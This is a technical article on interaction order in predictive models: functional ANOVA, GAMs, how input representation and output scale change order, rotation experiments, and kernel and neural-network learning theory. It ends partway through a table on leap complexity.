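# What accuracy neural networks lose when limited to low-order feature interactions

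## Interaction order and what it means to cap it

Most predictive models in machine learning take a list of input features, such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and return one output. Some are sums of small parts that each depend on only one or two features. Others, including ordinary neural networks and gradient-boosted trees (long sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it), can combine any number of features in a single effect. A sum of small parts is easier to read and check, but it cannot represent an effect that arises only when many features combine. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how many such effects real tasks contain, and researchers have tried to measure it on tables, recommendation logs, proteins, images and text.

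The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* explains interactions with a model that predicts a house's price from its size and location. In one version, a small house in a bad location costs 150,000, a big size adds 100,000 and a good location adds 50,000. Size adds the same amount in either location, so a constant and two separate effects reproduce all four prices. In the other version, the big house in the good location costs 400,000 and the other prices are unchanged. Size now adds 200,000 in a good location and 100,000 in a bad one. A constant and separate effects for size and location can't reproduce these prices, and the extra 100,000 is the interaction.

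| Location | Size | Price without interaction | Price with interaction | Closest sum of separate effects to the price with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | big | 300,000 | 400,000 | 375,000 |
| good | small | 200,000 | 200,000 | 225,000 |
| bad | big | 250,000 | 250,000 | 275,000 |
| bad | small | 150,000 | 150,000 | 125,000 |

The last column assumes that the four types of house are equally common and that the fit minimises squared error. The interaction looks like a bonus of 100,000, but the sum misses each price by only 25,000. The separate effects absorb most of the bonus by raising the average value of a big size and of a good location. They explain about 93% of the variance in price (the average squared distance from the mean). A restricted model loses only the part of an interaction that simpler terms cannot reproduce, which is one reason losses in real comparisons are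 often smaller than one might expect.

### Order, degree and depth

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, define feature interactions for any function. A set of features interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature in the set. The interaction order is the number of features in the set. In their example, x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), features 1 and 2 form an interaction of order 2, and features 2, 3 and 4 form one of order 3. By this definition, a set can interact only if all its smaller subsets of two or more features also interact.

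An order cap is the largest interaction order that a model may use. Under a cap of Q, the model is a sum of functions that each depend on at most Q features (*The SKIM-FA Kernel*, 2021). A cap of 1 gives the generalized additive model, or GAM, which Lou, Caruana and Gehrke write as g(y) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012). Each fᵢ is a shape function, a curve that the model learns for one feature. The fixed function g is the link. For yes-or-no outcomes it is usually logistic, so the curves add up to log-odds. A GA2M adds functions of selected pairs of features to a GAM, which raises the cap to 2. The cap applies to the sum, before the inverse of the link converts it into a prediction. For example, a price equal to a size factor times a location factor has order 2 without a link, but order 1 with a logarithmic link, which turns the product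 into a sum. The choice of input variables can also change the order.

Interaction order differs from polynomial degree, the highest total power in a polynomial. The term x₁³ has degree 3 and order 1, while x₁x₂ has degree 2 and order 2. A polynomial of degree D has no interaction of order above D, because a product of D factors contains at most D different features. An order cap puts no limit on degree, so the curves of a GAM can be as irregular as the data support. A linear model and a GAM both have order 1, but curvature improved accuracy more than interactions did on the eleven real datasets that Lou and colleagues tested. On average, linear and logistic regression made errors 45% larger than GAMs with spline curves, while random forests (averages of many deep decision trees), which can use high-order interactions, made errors only 16% smaller than those GAMs.

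Capping the interaction order of each layer restricts a neural network much less than capping the order of the whole network. Tsang and colleagues prove that features can interact only if they feed a common hidden unit; adding up separate units at the output creates no interaction. If each layer can only multiply pairs of its inputs, one layer can compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and the next can multiply these products to get a result of order 4. After L layers the order can reach 2ᴸ, which is 1,024 for ten layers. To cap the whole network at order K, its designer has to build separate small networks, each with access to at most K features, and add their outputs. Tree ensembles are simpler to cap. If every tree has a depth of at most two, each leaf depends on at most two features, so the sum of all the trees has order at most 2 (*Functional Decomposition*, another chapter of the same textbook).

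### How much of a function each order explains

The definition settles whether an interaction exists, but not how much of the output it accounts for. The standard tool for that is the functional ANOVA (from "analysis of variance"). It splits a function of d features into one term for every subset of the features:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(x₁, …, x_d)

There are 2ᵈ terms. When the features are independent, the terms have explicit formulas, which date from work by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. The constant f₀ is the average output. The term fᵢ is the average output for a given value of xᵢ, minus f₀. The term fᵢⱼ is the average output for given values of both features, minus fᵢ, fⱼ and f₀, and so on for larger subsets. Terms for different subsets are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f.

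Suppose three independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂x₃. The average output is zero. Given x₁ alone, the other terms average to zero, so the average of f is 2x₁. Given x₁ and x₂, the average is 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and subtracting the two single-feature effects leaves x₁x₂. Each term in the formula is therefore one ANOVA term, and its variance is the square of its coefficient.

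| Term | Order | Variance | Share explained under a cap at this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 80% |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 1 | 96% |
| 0.5x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 0.25 | 100% |

The total variance is 6.25, and no model with a cap of 2 can explain more than 96% of it, however much data it has. Features 1 and 3 interact by the definition of Tsang and colleagues, since for any fixed x₂ the effect of x₁ depends on x₃. But this dependence cancels when averaged over x₂, so the ANOVA term for the pair is zero and a pairwise model gains nothing by including it.

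These shares depend on both the function and the data. If x₂ equals +1 in 75% of cases instead of half, the product x₁x₂ usually equals x₁, and the same formula gives 87.5% under a cap of 1 and about 97.7% under a cap of 2.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, applied a decomposition of this kind to models trained on six tabular datasets, including bike rentals, Californian house prices and census incomes. Terms of order 1 and 2 reproduced more than 80% of the variance in the predictions of every model, including boosted trees and neural networks. This figure describes the predictions of fitted models, so it doesn't measure interactions they failed to learn. Some of the remaining variance also comes from estimation error rather than high-order interactions. On the Californian data, the decomposition recovered 86% of the variance for the boosted trees,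 but only 89% for an explainable boosting machine, a kind of GA2M with no terms above order 2. Most of the shortfall on that dataset probably comes from the simple estimator.

### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the variance no longer divides cleanly among the terms. If x₁ and x₂ in the worked example have a correlation of 0.8 and x₃ stays independent, the variance of 2x₁ + x₂ rises from 5 to 8.2. The additional 3.2 comes from the covariance between the two terms, so it can't be assigned to either one alone. The product x₁x₂ is now nearly always +1, so the interaction contributes little variance, and a model capped at order 1 captures about 95% of the variance instead of 80%.

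The total that a cap can capture is still a definite number, but it can be divided among the terms in more than one way. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1, so one analyst can describe it as two single effects plus an interaction and another as a pure product with no single effects. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses such rewritings to show that models with identical predictions can appear to have contradictory interpretations. If the features are independent, requiring all terms to be uncorrelated singles out one version. Correlated features generally have no version that meets this requirement, because even their single effects are correlated with each other.

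Statisticians therefore use a weaker rule, hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each term to be uncorrelated only with functions of subsets of its own features. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) prove in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* that this rule gives a unique split for correlated features if no group of features exactly determines another and the statistical dependence stays short of a degenerate extreme. Other reasonable rules give other splits. Hierarchical orthogonality still allows the term for features 1 and 2 to be correlated with the term for features 2 and 3, so the variances of the terms need not add up to the function's total variance.

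The ambiguity also affects fitting. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* that when x₁ and x₂ are strongly correlated, x₁x₂ resembles the square of either one. A procedure that fits single effects before pairs will put part of the interaction into curved single effects, so the fitted interaction will be weaker. The size of an interaction in a fitted model can therefore be misleading. Comparisons of test accuracy are safer because they depend only on the model's total prediction.

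### Why anyone wants a cap

A table with 30 features, which is small by current standards, has 435 pairs of features, 4,060 triples, 142,506 sets of five, and more than a billion subsets over all orders. A person can look through 30 curves in an afternoon, and perhaps a few dozen heat maps for the most important pairs. Functions of three or more features are hard to draw. A model that people will inspect part by part therefore needs few parts, which in practice means capping the interaction order at 1 or 2 and including only some of the pairs.

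Interpretability researchers, who study how people can understand what models compute, care about caps for this reason. Inspecting a model can reveal patterns that a test score doesn't show. Lengerich and colleagues cite a GAM for medical records that associated asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia, an unexpected pattern that a doctor would want to examine before relying on the predictions. The pattern is visible in one of the GAM's shape functions, but in an unrestricted model the effect of asthma may depend on every other feature, so no single curve would show it. A cap alone does not make a model readable, though. Lengerich and colleagues found that GAMs with pairwise terms, fitted to real datasets, could support contradictory conclusions until the researchers moved everything that single-feature effects could express out of the pairwise terms.

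Capping the order also leaves fewer coefficients to estimate. Ferrere and colleagues limit the order to K and the power of each feature to M, then count the remaining coefficients. For 30 features and powers up to 5, their formula gives 151 coefficients under a cap of 1, 11,026 under a cap of 2, and 518,526 under a cap of 3. Ten thousand rows of data are easily enough to determine the first model, but not the last without strong additional assumptions.

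### The three parts of a measured gap

The accuracy gap between capped and unrestricted models is the test performance of the best unrestricted model minus that of the best capped model. Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* splits a trained model's excess error, relative to the best possible predictor, into three parts. Approximation error comes from the limits of the model family, estimation error from having a finite sample, and optimization error from training that stops short of the best fit to that sample. Each part can differ between the two models, so the gap also has three components and doesn't directly measure how much high-order interaction the task contains.

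- What the capped model cannot express. This part is zero or positive whenever the unrestricted family contains the capped one, and it is the only part that reflects high-order interaction in the task.
- What the capped model saves by overfitting less. A smaller family usually has a smaller estimation error, so this part tends to reduce the cost and shrinks as the data grow.
- How well each model was fitted. The training algorithm, the tuning effort and the form of the shape functions can favour either side.

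Capping interaction order can improve accuracy even on a task that contains high-order interactions. In the earlier function with the term 0.5x₁x₂x₃, omitting the term adds 0.25 to a model's mean squared error. Including it requires estimating one more coefficient, which in least-squares regression adds error of roughly the noise variance divided by the number of rows. With 50 rows and a noise variance of 25, that is about 0.5, so the model without the term predicts better. With 1,000 rows it is about 0.025, and the model with the term predicts better.

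In the study by Lou and colleagues, about a third of the apparent loss from a cap at order 1 came from how the curves were fitted. All of their GAMs had this cap. If the average error of the GAMs with spline curves is set to 1.00, their best GAMs, which built the curves from boosted and bagged trees (averages of trees fitted to resampled data), had an error of 0.95, and random forests had 0.84. Lou and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to interactions, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test this separately.

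Some experimental designs come closer to isolating the first component. An experimenter can train one architecture under several caps, which keeps the fitting procedure nearly constant, or add training data and see whether the accuracy gap widens. Neither removes the problem entirely, and a gap near zero is the hardest result to interpret. It may mean that the task has little high-order interaction, or that the unrestricted model had too little data or too poor a training procedure to learn the high-order interactions that exist.

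## The same function can have high or low order depending on its inputs

A function's interaction order depends on which variables are chosen as its inputs. For example, the product x₁x₂ is a pure pairwise interaction between x₁ and x₂, so no GAM on those inputs can represent it. But if the inputs are instead the sum u = x₁ + x₂ and the difference v = x₁ − x₂, the product equals u²/4 − v²/4, which is a function of u plus a function of v. The order falls from 2 to 1 and a GAM can represent the product exactly, even though u and v carry the same information as x₁ and x₂.

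Partly rotating the axes removes part of the interaction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and equal variance. Rotating the two axes by an angle θ gives new variables that are also independent, and single-feature curves in these variables explain a share sin²(2θ) of the variance of x₁x₂.

| Rotation of the axes | Share of the variance of x₁x₂ that a GAM can explain |
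|---|---|
| 0° (the original features) | 0% |
| 15° | 25% |
| 30° | 75% |
| 45° (u and v, up to scale) | 100% |

A GAM cannot capture the remaining variance. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) adds that, when features are independent, explaining an unrestricted model with one curve per feature loses the same share of the model's variance as fitting an additive model from the start.

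### Changes that alter the order, and changes that do not

Every polynomial of degree 2 becomes additive when its axes are rotated. With 30 features it may contain 435 pairwise products, but its second-degree coefficients form a symmetric matrix, and along the eigenvectors of that matrix the polynomial is a sum of 30 one-variable functions. Engineers use such polynomials as local approximations when they tune an industrial process. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) point out that near an optimum, interactions would be absent only if the natural axes of the approximation lined up with the measured variables, and they see no general reason to expect that. They suggest not describing such cases in terms of main effects and interactions.

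Cubic terms are harder to remove by rotating the axes. With thirty features there are 4,960 cubic terms, but a rotation plus one cubic curve per new axis has only 465 adjustable numbers, so most cubic polynomials keep some interaction under any rotation. Rotation can change a polynomial's interaction order but not its degree.

Parity shows a much larger fall in order. The parity of k bits is 1 if an odd number of them equal 1, and 0 otherwise. If the bits are independent and fair, any k − 1 of them give no information about the answer. All the variance is therefore in the term of order k, and a model limited to order k − 1 can do no better than guess. But parity depends only on the sum of the bits, so it has order 1 if the sum is an input. For ten bits, a model then has to learn 11 values, one for each possible sum, instead of 1,024. Some difficulty remains because parity switches between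 0 and 1 each time the sum rises by 1, so a polynomial in the sum needs degree 10 to match it.

Other changes to the inputs do not affect the order. Replacing each feature with an invertible function of itself, such as income with its logarithm, preserves which sets of features interact, because a function that ignores income also ignores its logarithm. For example, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that shifting the features in a least-squares regression leaves the coefficient of x₁x₂ unchanged and alters only the meaning of the single-feature coefficients. With features coded 0 and 1, the coefficient of x₁ is its effect when x₂ is 0. After subtracting ½ from both features, it is the average of the effects of x₁ at the two values of x₂.

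For the same reason, taking the logarithm of every input does not make a product of k positive variables additive. In the new variables zᵢ = log xᵢ, the product is exp(z₁ + … + z_k), which still has order k. The product becomes additive only if the analyst also takes the logarithm of the output or supplies the sum of the zᵢ as a single input.

### Choosing a representation in advance

Every function has order 1 if f(x) itself is allowed as an input, and the definition of order does not rule this out. Neural networks come close to doing this. The output of an ordinary network is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer, sometimes followed by a fixed link function, so the network has order 1 in its learned features. The claim that a task needs only low-order interactions is therefore uninformative unless it refers to a representation chosen beforehand, for reasons other than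 its effect on the order.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, observe that columns in tabular data, such as age and weight, usually mean something individually. But some columns are only coordinates, such as latitude and longitude in the Californian house-price data. If prices fall with distance from a coast that runs diagonally across the map, this effect has order 2 in latitude and longitude but order 1 in distance from the coast. A person who knew the region might well have recorded the distance instead.

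Scientists sometimes choose the inputs on physical grounds. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) classifies images of ultracold gases by fitting an explainable boosting machine to parameters that describe the excitation in the gas. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most, would compress the images efficiently, but its components need not correspond to anything physical. The choice of inputs is harder to defend for image models that add up patches or learned concepts, because a neural network computes the quantities that they add.

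### The scale of the output

The order also depends on the scale of the output. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. On a 100 km car journey, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h. The original speed and the increase therefore interact when the outcome is travel time, but not when it is speed.

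In real data, the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study in which the risk of lung cancer, relative to people with neither exposure, was 21.7 for smoking alone, 10.2 for asbestos alone, and 43.1 for both. Adding the separate excess risks to the baseline of 1 predicts 30.9 for both exposures, while multiplying the relative risks predicts 221.3. The interaction is therefore positive on the original scale and negative on a logarithmic one. Raising the relative risks to a power of about 0.57 would remove the interaction, but Berrington de González and Cox warn against using a scale that nobody can interpret just to make effects additive.

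Sampling error adds to the ambiguity, since the departure from additive risks in that study was not statistically significant. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction* (2023) found a clear departure in other data on the same two exposures. The exposures together accounted for 437.6 more deaths per 100,000 people than the sum of their separate effects (95% confidence interval 213.8 to 661.3).

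Psychologists have debated the problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined testing memory after 5 and 20 seconds under two learning conditions, with the proportion of correct answers falling faster under one than the other. Researchers use such tests to study the quality of the stored information, which they cannot observe. Loftus drew four rising curves that might relate quality to the proportion of correct answers. With two of them, quality also fell faster in that condition. With another it fell equally fast in both conditions, and with the last it fell more slowly in that condition. If researchers know only that the curve rises, they can safely interpret only crossover interactions, in which one factor reverses or cancels the effect of the other.

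Few published interactions clearly pass this test. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified the 66 significant interactions between two two-level factors in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*. Only four were crossovers that no rescaling could remove. Another 20 were removable, and the remaining 42 were borderline because their classification depends on whether two conditions have exactly equal results. They had to classify about half of the 66 by eye because the articles did not report all the necessary tests. A later review, Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, extends the warning to yes-or-no outcomes and bounded scales.

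Rescaling the output can't remove every interaction, however. In a large British cohort that Berrington de González and Cox cite, one type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54) and a lower risk among obese women (0.67). No increasing transformation can make these opposite effects equal. If x₁ can be positive or negative, the effect of x₂ on the product x₁x₂ also changes direction, so rescaling can't remove that interaction, although rotating the inputs to u and v does.

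Even when no feature's effect reverses direction, a single transformation of the output may not make a function of three or more features additive. For example, in x₁x₂ + x₃ with all features positive, raising x₁ by one unit and lowering x₃ by x₂ units leaves the output unchanged, so the change in x₃ needed to offset a change in x₁ depends on x₂. In an additive model with any increasing link, it cannot depend on x₂.

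These choices affect measured accuracy gaps. GAMs usually have a logarithmic link for counts, but by default they often leave other numerical targets untransformed, as in *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023). A benchmark may also transform the target before any model is trained. Grinsztajn and colleagues took logarithms of heavy-tailed targets such as house prices, which has much the same effect as a logarithmic link. A GAM's accuracy gap could be larger on the raw prices than on the transformed prices, even though the underlying data are identical. Protein measurements need similar care, because an instrument's reading may be a curved function of the property biologists want to know.

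### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

Excluding f(x) from the inputs doesn't fully solve the problem of representation. In the 1950s, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that every continuous function of n variables on the unit cube has the form

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q g_q( φ_q1(x₁) + … + φ_qn(xₙ) ), with q running from 1 to 2n + 1.

The inner functions φ do not depend on f, so one can compute 2n + 1 new inputs, each a sum of transformed features, without knowing the task. Every continuous function is then a GAM in these inputs, with shape functions g₁ to g₂ₙ₊₁. For 30 features, 61 fixed inputs suffice. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) gives a version that also covers discontinuous functions.

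A cruder construction shows why this helps so little with prediction. Take two numbers between 0 and 1, write each with two decimals, and interleave the digits, so that 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.3572. This is a sum of one function of the first number (0.3070) and one function of the second (0.0502). The result identifies both numbers, so any function of the pair can be written as a function of this single input. But the new function is extremely irregular. The pair (0.39, 0.99) becomes 0.3999 and the pair (0.40, 0.00) becomes 0.4000, so the second number drops from 0.99 to 0 between adjacent inputs. The new function has to jump there even if the original is smooth, and similar jumps occur throughout. Learning it means estimating up to 10,000 separate values, one for each pair. For 30 features at the same precision, the number would be 10⁶⁰.

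Kolmogorov's construction avoids these breaks in the inputs, but it has a related defect. Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, notes that the outer function can vary wildly even when f is smooth. The inner functions in the original proof have no derivative at any point, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025). Later constructions bound their slopes, but smoothing them further destroys the exact representation. The theorem reduces the order to 1 by moving all the complexity into one-variable functions that no realistic amount of data could determine. So a useful claim about low order must also require the individual terms to be simple enough to learn.

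Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which became popular in 2024, use the sums and learned curves from the theorem, but with smoother curves and more layers. *Singularity Formation* (2026) presents them as promising because many functions in science are smooth and consist of simple steps, each involving few variables. This doesn't imply a low interaction order in the original features. Each KAN node adds up one-variable functions, but the order can still grow from layer to layer, as in other deep networks.

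### Rotating the columns of real tables

Grinsztajn and colleagues tested whether the original columns matter by rotating the data. In each of their 15 classification datasets with numerical features, they gave every feature an approximately normal distribution, then multiplied every row by the same random rotation matrix. Each new column was a weighted sum of all the old ones. A rotation is reversible, so the best possible accuracy did not change. They then trained tree ensembles and neural networks on up to 10,000 rows per dataset, with extensive tuning.

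The rotation reversed the ranking of the models, and the tree ensembles, which had led, fell behind the neural networks. Only the ResNets, which are plain layered networks with shortcut connections, kept their accuracy, because their training treats all directions in the input space alike. The FT-Transformer, a network that converts each column into its own vector before combining the vectors, lost accuracy and ended up behind the ResNets. The affected models lost less accuracy when the researchers discarded the least important half of the columns before rotating.

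This happens partly because a random rotation raises the order of any curved effect. Suppose the output is x₁², and the d features are independent and normal with mean 0 and equal variance. In the original columns, a single curve in x₁ describes the output completely. After a random rotation, x₁ is a weighted sum of all d new columns, and squaring it produces a product for every pair of new columns. On average, a GAM on the new columns can then explain only 3/(d + 2) of the variance.

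| Number of columns | Variance of x₁² that a GAM explains after a random rotation, on average | Pairs that a pairwise model needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1 |
| 10 | 25% | 45 |
| 30 | 9% | 435 |
| 100 | 3% | 4,950 |

Rotation raises the order of a sharp threshold in one column even more, since the threshold becomes a function of all the new columns with no cap on its order. Decision trees split on one column at a time, so they need one split to represent the original threshold but a long staircase of splits to approximate the rotated one. Trees have no order cap, so the accuracy they lose under rotation comes from estimation error, not from a limit on what they can express.

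But the rotation test cannot isolate the effect of interaction order, because rotation also mixes irrelevant columns with relevant ones. If only ten of thirty columns matter, all thirty usually matter after rotation. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Andrew Ng that the amount of data any rotation-invariant method needs grows, in the worst case, at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

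Later work confirms that this happens even without interactions. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) studies yes-or-no labels whose log-odds are a linear function of a few features. Such a function has order 1 however the axes are rotated, but rotation-invariant methods have an excess error of at least the order of (d − 1)/n for d features and n rows. Going from 11 features to 1,001 therefore multiplies this bound by a hundred. In *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024), a rotation-invariant network and one that was not both reached 85% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. After the number of pixels was doubled by adding random noise, the rotation-invariant network was worse at ignoring the noise pixels.

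*ExcelFormer* (2023), which introduces a neural network for tables, reports a test that bears more directly on interactions. In the test, the FT-Transformer gets two components that restrict how its columns influence each other, one of which makes interactions weak at the start of training. On small datasets padded with noise columns, random rotation reduced the modified network's accuracy more than the original's. This fits the idea that a bias toward weak interactions helps most when the columns are the natural units, but the noise columns make it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from interactions.

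The original columns are better than random mixtures of them, but they are not always the best axes. *Regression Trees Know Calculus* (2024) used fitted trees to estimate the directions in which the output changes most, and added features along these directions to eight benchmark datasets. Regression trees and random forests did at least as well with these features as with random directions, principal components or no rotation, and did significantly better on two datasets, Kin40k and Keggu. Because the directions are estimated using the target, the added features already contain some information about it. An improvement that holds on test data is real, but it doesn't show that the task had low order in its original representation.

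Some columns have no natural axes. When a table includes images or text, practitioners often run them through a pretrained network and append the resulting numbers as extra columns. *RoFE* (2026) randomly rotates these columns, leaves the ordinary ones alone, and averages a pretrained tabular model's predictions over four rotations. An interaction order counted in such columns would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

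Encodings that expand each column separately leave the interaction order of the task unchanged, because they never mix columns. *From Uniform to Learned Knots* (2026) compares ways of replacing a number with the values of several splines, which are smooth bumps along its range, and *Closing the gap on tabular data with Fourier and Implicit Categorical Features* (2026) uses sine waves and bins. These encodings can make a jagged single-feature curve much easier for a network to learn. Grinsztajn and colleagues suspect that earlier encodings helped largely because they break rotation invariance. Whichever explanation is right, a network that improves after such an encoding was not lacking high-order interactions.

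## Theory: kernels limited to low-degree polynomials and networks that learn features

Rotation-invariant kernel methods favour no direction in the input space. Theorists have shown that when the inputs have many features and no special structure, these methods learn only a low-degree polynomial from a given amount of data, even though they can express any continuous function.

A kernel method compares a new input with every training input and adds up the results:

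f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

The kernel K is a similarity function that the analyst fixes in advance, such as one that decays with the distance between two inputs. Training chooses only the n coefficients. Very wide neural networks can behave the same way. If the weights barely move from their random starting values, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, and training gives the same predictions as a kernel method whose kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, depends on the architecture. Such a network learns no new features.

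### The low-degree limit

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues assume that the inputs have d features and are spread evenly over a sphere, and that the kernel depends only on the inner product of its two inputs. On the sphere, any target function splits into uncorrelated parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, much as the functional ANOVA splits a function by interaction order. Suppose the number of samples n is about d^(l+δ), with l a whole number and δ between 0 and 1. Then kernel ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, learns the parts of degree up to l almost perfectly and none of the rest, so its error is close to the variance of the parts above degree l. No other choice of the coefficients a₁, …, aₙ does better.

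The theorem also requires the kernel to contain every degree up to l, as most common kernels do, and the label noise to be independent of the inputs. It applies in the limit of large d, so with a few dozen features the boundaries between degrees are blurred.

Most of the result follows from counting polynomials. There are roughly dᵏ/k! independent polynomials of degree k on the sphere. A kernel that depends only on inner products gives all polynomials of the same degree the same weight, so it cannot favour the ones that make up the target. With n training inputs, the predictor is a combination of n functions, which span at most n of the dᵏ/k! directions. Averaged over random training inputs, the predictor can therefore capture at most a fraction n/(dᵏ/k!) of the variance of a target of degree k, which is close to zero when n is much smaller than dᵏ. For degrees up to l, there are more samples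 than polynomials, and the fit works like an ordinary regression on those polynomials. The higher-degree parts of the kernel act much like an additional ridge penalty, so a kernel method can fit its training data almost exactly and still predict new data nearly as well as the theorem allows.

The limit applies to polynomial degree, which caps interaction order at the same number but also rules out some functions of low order. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example x₁³ − 3x₁, which has order 1, so a GAM can represent it with a single curve. A rotation-invariant kernel needs close to d³ samples to beat a constant prediction on it, where d is the number of features, because the kernel can't single out the first feature. With 100 features, there are 171,600 independent cubic polynomials to choose from. Their simulations also used targets of order 1. A network with a random, fixed first layer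 failed to beat a constant on a sum of positive and negative squares of up to 100 features. The neural tangent model learned the squares but did no better than a constant on a sum of cubic curves.

### The limit applied to photographs

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072. Since 50,000 is about 3,072^1.35, the theorem would allow only a linear fit.

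| Degree | Independent polynomials for d = 3,072 | Largest average share of variance that 50,000 samples can capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 100% |
| 2 | 4,720,127 | 1.1% |
| 3 | about 4.8 billion | 0.001% |

Real kernels do much better. A linear classifier on the raw pixels gets roughly 40% of test images right, while a simple kernel based on the distance between images gets about 60% right, according to Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*. This kernel is rotation-invariant, so the theorem would apply to it if photographs were spread evenly over a sphere.

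Adlam and colleagues also trained kernels on up to five million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. The test loss fell steadily, as a power law, over four to five orders of magnitude in dataset size, even for the kernel of a fully connected network, which is rotation-invariant. The theorem predicts that the error should hardly change between about ten thousand images and several hundred thousand.

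Photographs violate the assumption because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so most of the variance lies in a small number of smooth patterns. Ghorbani and colleagues had suggested that data close to a low-dimensional subspace might behave as if d were smaller, and their *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) develops this idea for inputs made up of blocks of directions with different sizes and variances. There, an effective dimension replaces d, and the degree that a kernel can fit differs between blocks. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 30, for example, 50,000 images would be about 30^3.2, enough for a cubic fit. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how many interactions a kernel can learn from images. More generally, the learnable degree depends on the number of samples relative to the number of directions in which the inputs vary.

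### How trained networks get past the limit

A network whose weights move during training can learn which directions in the input the target depends on. The simplest case is a single-index target σ(w·x), where a fixed curve σ is applied to one weighted sum of the d features. A network with one neuron can represent this target exactly. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent learns it from about d log d samples, under technical conditions on σ. Unless σ is a polynomial, any rotation-invariant kernel keeps a non-zero error even if the sample size grows as a large fixed power of d.

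If σ is not a polynomial and all the weights are non-zero, this target has interaction order d, the highest possible, in the original features. A network can still learn it from little more than d samples, because the target has order 1 along the direction w and training only has to find the d numbers that define w.

Sparse targets depend on a few unknown columns out of d. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two such functions of features that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability:

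- h₁ = z₁z₂z₃
- h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

The functions h₁ and h₂ both have order 3, and any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ samples to learn either. A two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on successive small batches of data, learns h₂ but not h₁ from a number of samples proportional to d.

The difference comes from the lower-order terms. In h₂, z₁ alone is correlated with the output, so the gradient quickly points to the first column. Once some neurons respond to z₁, the product z₁z₂ gives a gradient on the second column, and then z₁z₂z₃ gives one on the third. In h₁, no single column or pair of columns is correlated with the output, so the network must align with all three columns at once, and the initial gradient towards them is tiny.

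Abbe and colleagues call a function a merged staircase if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new column. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ is a merged staircase because the first four terms introduce every column in the last. The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ is not, because z₃z₄ introduces two new columns at once. They prove that two-layer networks that see each example once can learn a function with a number of samples proportional to d only if it is a merged staircase. The property is also sufficient, apart from some exceptional choices of coefficients.

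### Leap complexity

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) extend this to functions with larger gaps. The leap of a function is the smallest k for which its products can be ordered so that each adds at most k new columns. A merged staircase has leap 1. A parity of k columns, which is their product when the features are coded +1 and −1, has leap k. They conjecture that a network trained on each example once needs about d samples for leap 1 and about d^(k−1) for a larger leap k.

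The table applies this to three functions of order 6 with 100 columns. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the large differences between its entries are meaningful. Every product has the same variance, so the last column can be calculated by counting terms.

| Target | Leap | Samples for a fixed kernel | Samples for a trained network | Variance explained under a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
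| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | d⁶ = 10¹² | d⁵ = 10¹⁰ | 0% |
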